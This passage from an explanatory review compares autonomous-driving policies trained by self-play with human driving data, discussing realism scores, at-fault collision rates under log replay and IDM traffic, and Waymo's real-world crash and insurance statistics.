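In the videos that Cornelisse and colleagues published, the spiced policy keeps larger gaps, avoids cutting in and gives way at junctions. They also measured how far each policy was from the human driver's position at the same moment. The average distance along the road fell from 13.3 metres for the plain policy to 5.6 for the spiced one, and the average sideways distance fell from 2.4 metres to 1.3. They attribute most of the plain policy's distance along the road to driving very fast, and its sideways distance to swerving around the replayed cars.

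A slower car has more time to brake and hits things less hard, so the spiced policy is more cautious in the everyday sense. But the rewards for crashing and arriving are unchanged, and the penalty would push the policy just as strongly towards tailgating if the recorded drivers tailgated. The policy drives more carefully because the recorded humans drove more slowly than a policy trained on discounted rewards does.

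Another possibility is that the policy crashes less because it does what the surrounding human drivers were expecting. Under log replay this helps automatically, since the replayed cars leave room for a car that moves as the recorded one did. If this were the main benefit, it should shrink when IDM cars replace the recordings. These are the at-fault rates in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, each repeated ten times:

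| | Log replay | IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training scenes, no human data | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 training scenes, 30 minutes | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 training scenes, no human data | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 50,000 training scenes, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The human data cut the rate under replay by more than 40 per cent in both cases. Among IDM cars, the rate fell by about a quarter in one case and rose slightly in the other, with standard errors of about 0.4 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching the recorded drivers. That can't explain all of it, because collisions among copies of the policy also fell, from 1.0 to 0.2 per cent, in a test with no recorded drivers.

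Wei and colleagues added a similar human-data penalty to their reward-conditioned policy during a billion steps of further training. In interactive scenes with log replay, the BehaviorBench score stayed at 55.7. Among IDM cars, the score fell from 49.0 to 44.9 in interactive scenes but rose from 62.6 to 69.3 in random ones. This is a weak test of the original method, which trains a policy from scratch for 20 times as long. The score also depends on comfort, lane position and arriving in time.

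Two experiments could help separate caution from predictability. Researchers could limit the plain policy's speed until it takes as long as the spiced one, which would show how much of the improvement comes from speed alone. They could also start the replayed cars a second early or late. A policy should then keep most of its advantage if it leaves safe gaps, and lose it if it depends on human timing.

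### Realism scores

Researchers also measure directly how closely a policy's driving resembles human driving. The usual test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. In the version that Distelzweig and colleagues used, the policy drives all the cars in a recorded scene for about eight seconds, and the simulator repeats this 32 times. The software then compares the simulated drives with the recording on nine features:

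- speed, acceleration, and the equivalent two measures for turning
- distance to the nearest object, TTC and collisions
- distance to the road edge and leaving the road

For each feature, the software uses the 32 simulated drives to estimate how probable the human's value was. For example, if the human was 12 metres from the nearest object and about half of the simulated drives have a distance in the same range, that feature scores about 0.5. The overall score is a weighted average of the nine feature scores. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, random actions score 0.41, PPO 0.64 and SMART 0.74. The human recordings score only 0.80.

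The score falls when a policy drives differently from humans in either direction, so extra caution can lower it. These are some of the results for the three styles of the reward-conditioned policy:

| | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.131 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.362 | 0.345 | 0.298 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.372 |
| TTC | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
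| Collisions | 0.901 | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| Overall | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.682 |

The aggressive and cautious styles have almost the same overall score, although they take very different amounts of risk, so the score alone doesn't show which style is safer. The aggressive cars are closer to human speeds and distances, while the cautious cars are closer to the low human collision rate.

A policy can also resemble human drivers closely and still crash more. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the spiced policy and 0.680 for the plain one, but its at-fault collision rate under replay was more than twice the spiced policy's. Human drivers crash so rarely that a policy can closely match their usual speeds and gaps and still crash hundreds of times as often. A network trained by imitation also gets little practice at recovering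 from its own small errors, because the human drivers in the recordings didn't make them.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, found the same mismatch with a method related to spiced self-play. They anchored self-play to a much larger model of human driving, which also observed the whole scene while the policy observed only its surroundings. The resulting policy had a realism score of 0.741. That placed it between two imitation models, SMART at 0.720 and CAT-K at 0.766, but it collided less often than either. (CAT-K is a version of SMART with additional training in a closed loop.)

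Chang and colleagues also describe cases where the score rewards the wrong behaviour. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while their policy carried on along the road without touching the kerb. The policy got a low score for its position on the map, although both choices were reasonable. Sensor errors can make a recorded car appear to hit something or leave the road, and a policy that reproduces the error then scores higher than one that drives properly.

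Realistic traffic can still be useful for testing other policies. Chang and colleagues scored 38 planners, including 18 trained by self-play, in three kinds of traffic: log replay, cars driven by CAT-K, and cars driven by their own policy. Scores in their policy's traffic agreed less with the replay scores than scores in CAT-K traffic did, especially for collisions. They interpret this as a sign that their cars react more realistically. The result shows that the choice of traffic changes the planners' relative scores, but it is weak evidence of realism, since erratic traffic could also lower agreement with replay.

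### Simulated records and human crash rates

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that Gigaflow's policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents in simulation. For reference, they cite human rates of about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The policy's record looks 3.6 times as good as the first rate and 120 times as good as the second.

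The gap between those two ratios already makes the comparison doubtful. A national rate includes motorway driving and leaves out crashes not reported to the police. City driving is probably the better comparison, since the simulated cars averaged only about 20 km/h. However, a simulator registers even the lightest contact, which makes the policy's record look worse next to police reports.

A bigger problem is that all the other cars were equally careful copies of the policy, so the test included no drunk, distracted or reckless drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movement used in training, and let the policy make decisions more often. The policy received the positions of nearby cars directly from the simulator, whereas a real car must detect them with cameras and other sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their results don't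 yet support claims about the physical world.

The same policy's results among IDM cars in Waymax show how much the traffic matters. It had five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes of less than 100 metres each, or at least one per 880 kilometres. Compared with the American average for human drivers, the policy seems more than 900 times as dangerous in Waymax and almost four times as safe in the other test. Neither ratio is a useful estimate for real roads. Perception errors and badly behaved IDM cars in the Waymax scenes contributed to some of the five collisions, and a contact in a simulator isn't equivalent to a police-reported crash.

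Crash rates under log replay are even further from human ones. If the spiced policy's drives also cover less than 100 metres each, its at-fault rate of 0.7 per cent means at least one at-fault collision every 14 kilometres on average.

### Cars on public roads

The crash records of driverless taxis avoid some of these problems because the other drivers are real. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues between human drivers and Waymo's driverless cars. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, the cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers. In the later one, which covered 56.7 million miles, the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

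Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports, and liability claims correspond more closely to at-fault collisions than a count of all crashes does. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

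These comparisons are much stronger than Gigaflow's because the researchers tried to match the human figures to where and how the cars drove. Simpler comparisons can mislead, even when they use data from real cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But its incidents include near-misses and software faults and come from several places, while the miles cover only California.

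Waymo's cars reached a total of 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. By the earlier calculation, that is too few miles to show that they have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, even if they had been in no fatal crashes.

All of these figures depend on the whole vehicle, including its sensors and software, and on the operator's choice of roads. They don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so we can't use them to confirm that a policy trained by self-play would do as well on the same streets. They also don't show what risks the software would take to save time.

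An operator could test this by running the same cars at a cautious and an assertive setting on the same roads. Differences in speed, headway and hard braking would probably appear within days, but a difference in crash rates would take far longer to detect. If the cautious cars had one crash per 500,000 miles and the assertive ones had a third more per mile, the operator would need about 80 million miles at each setting for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
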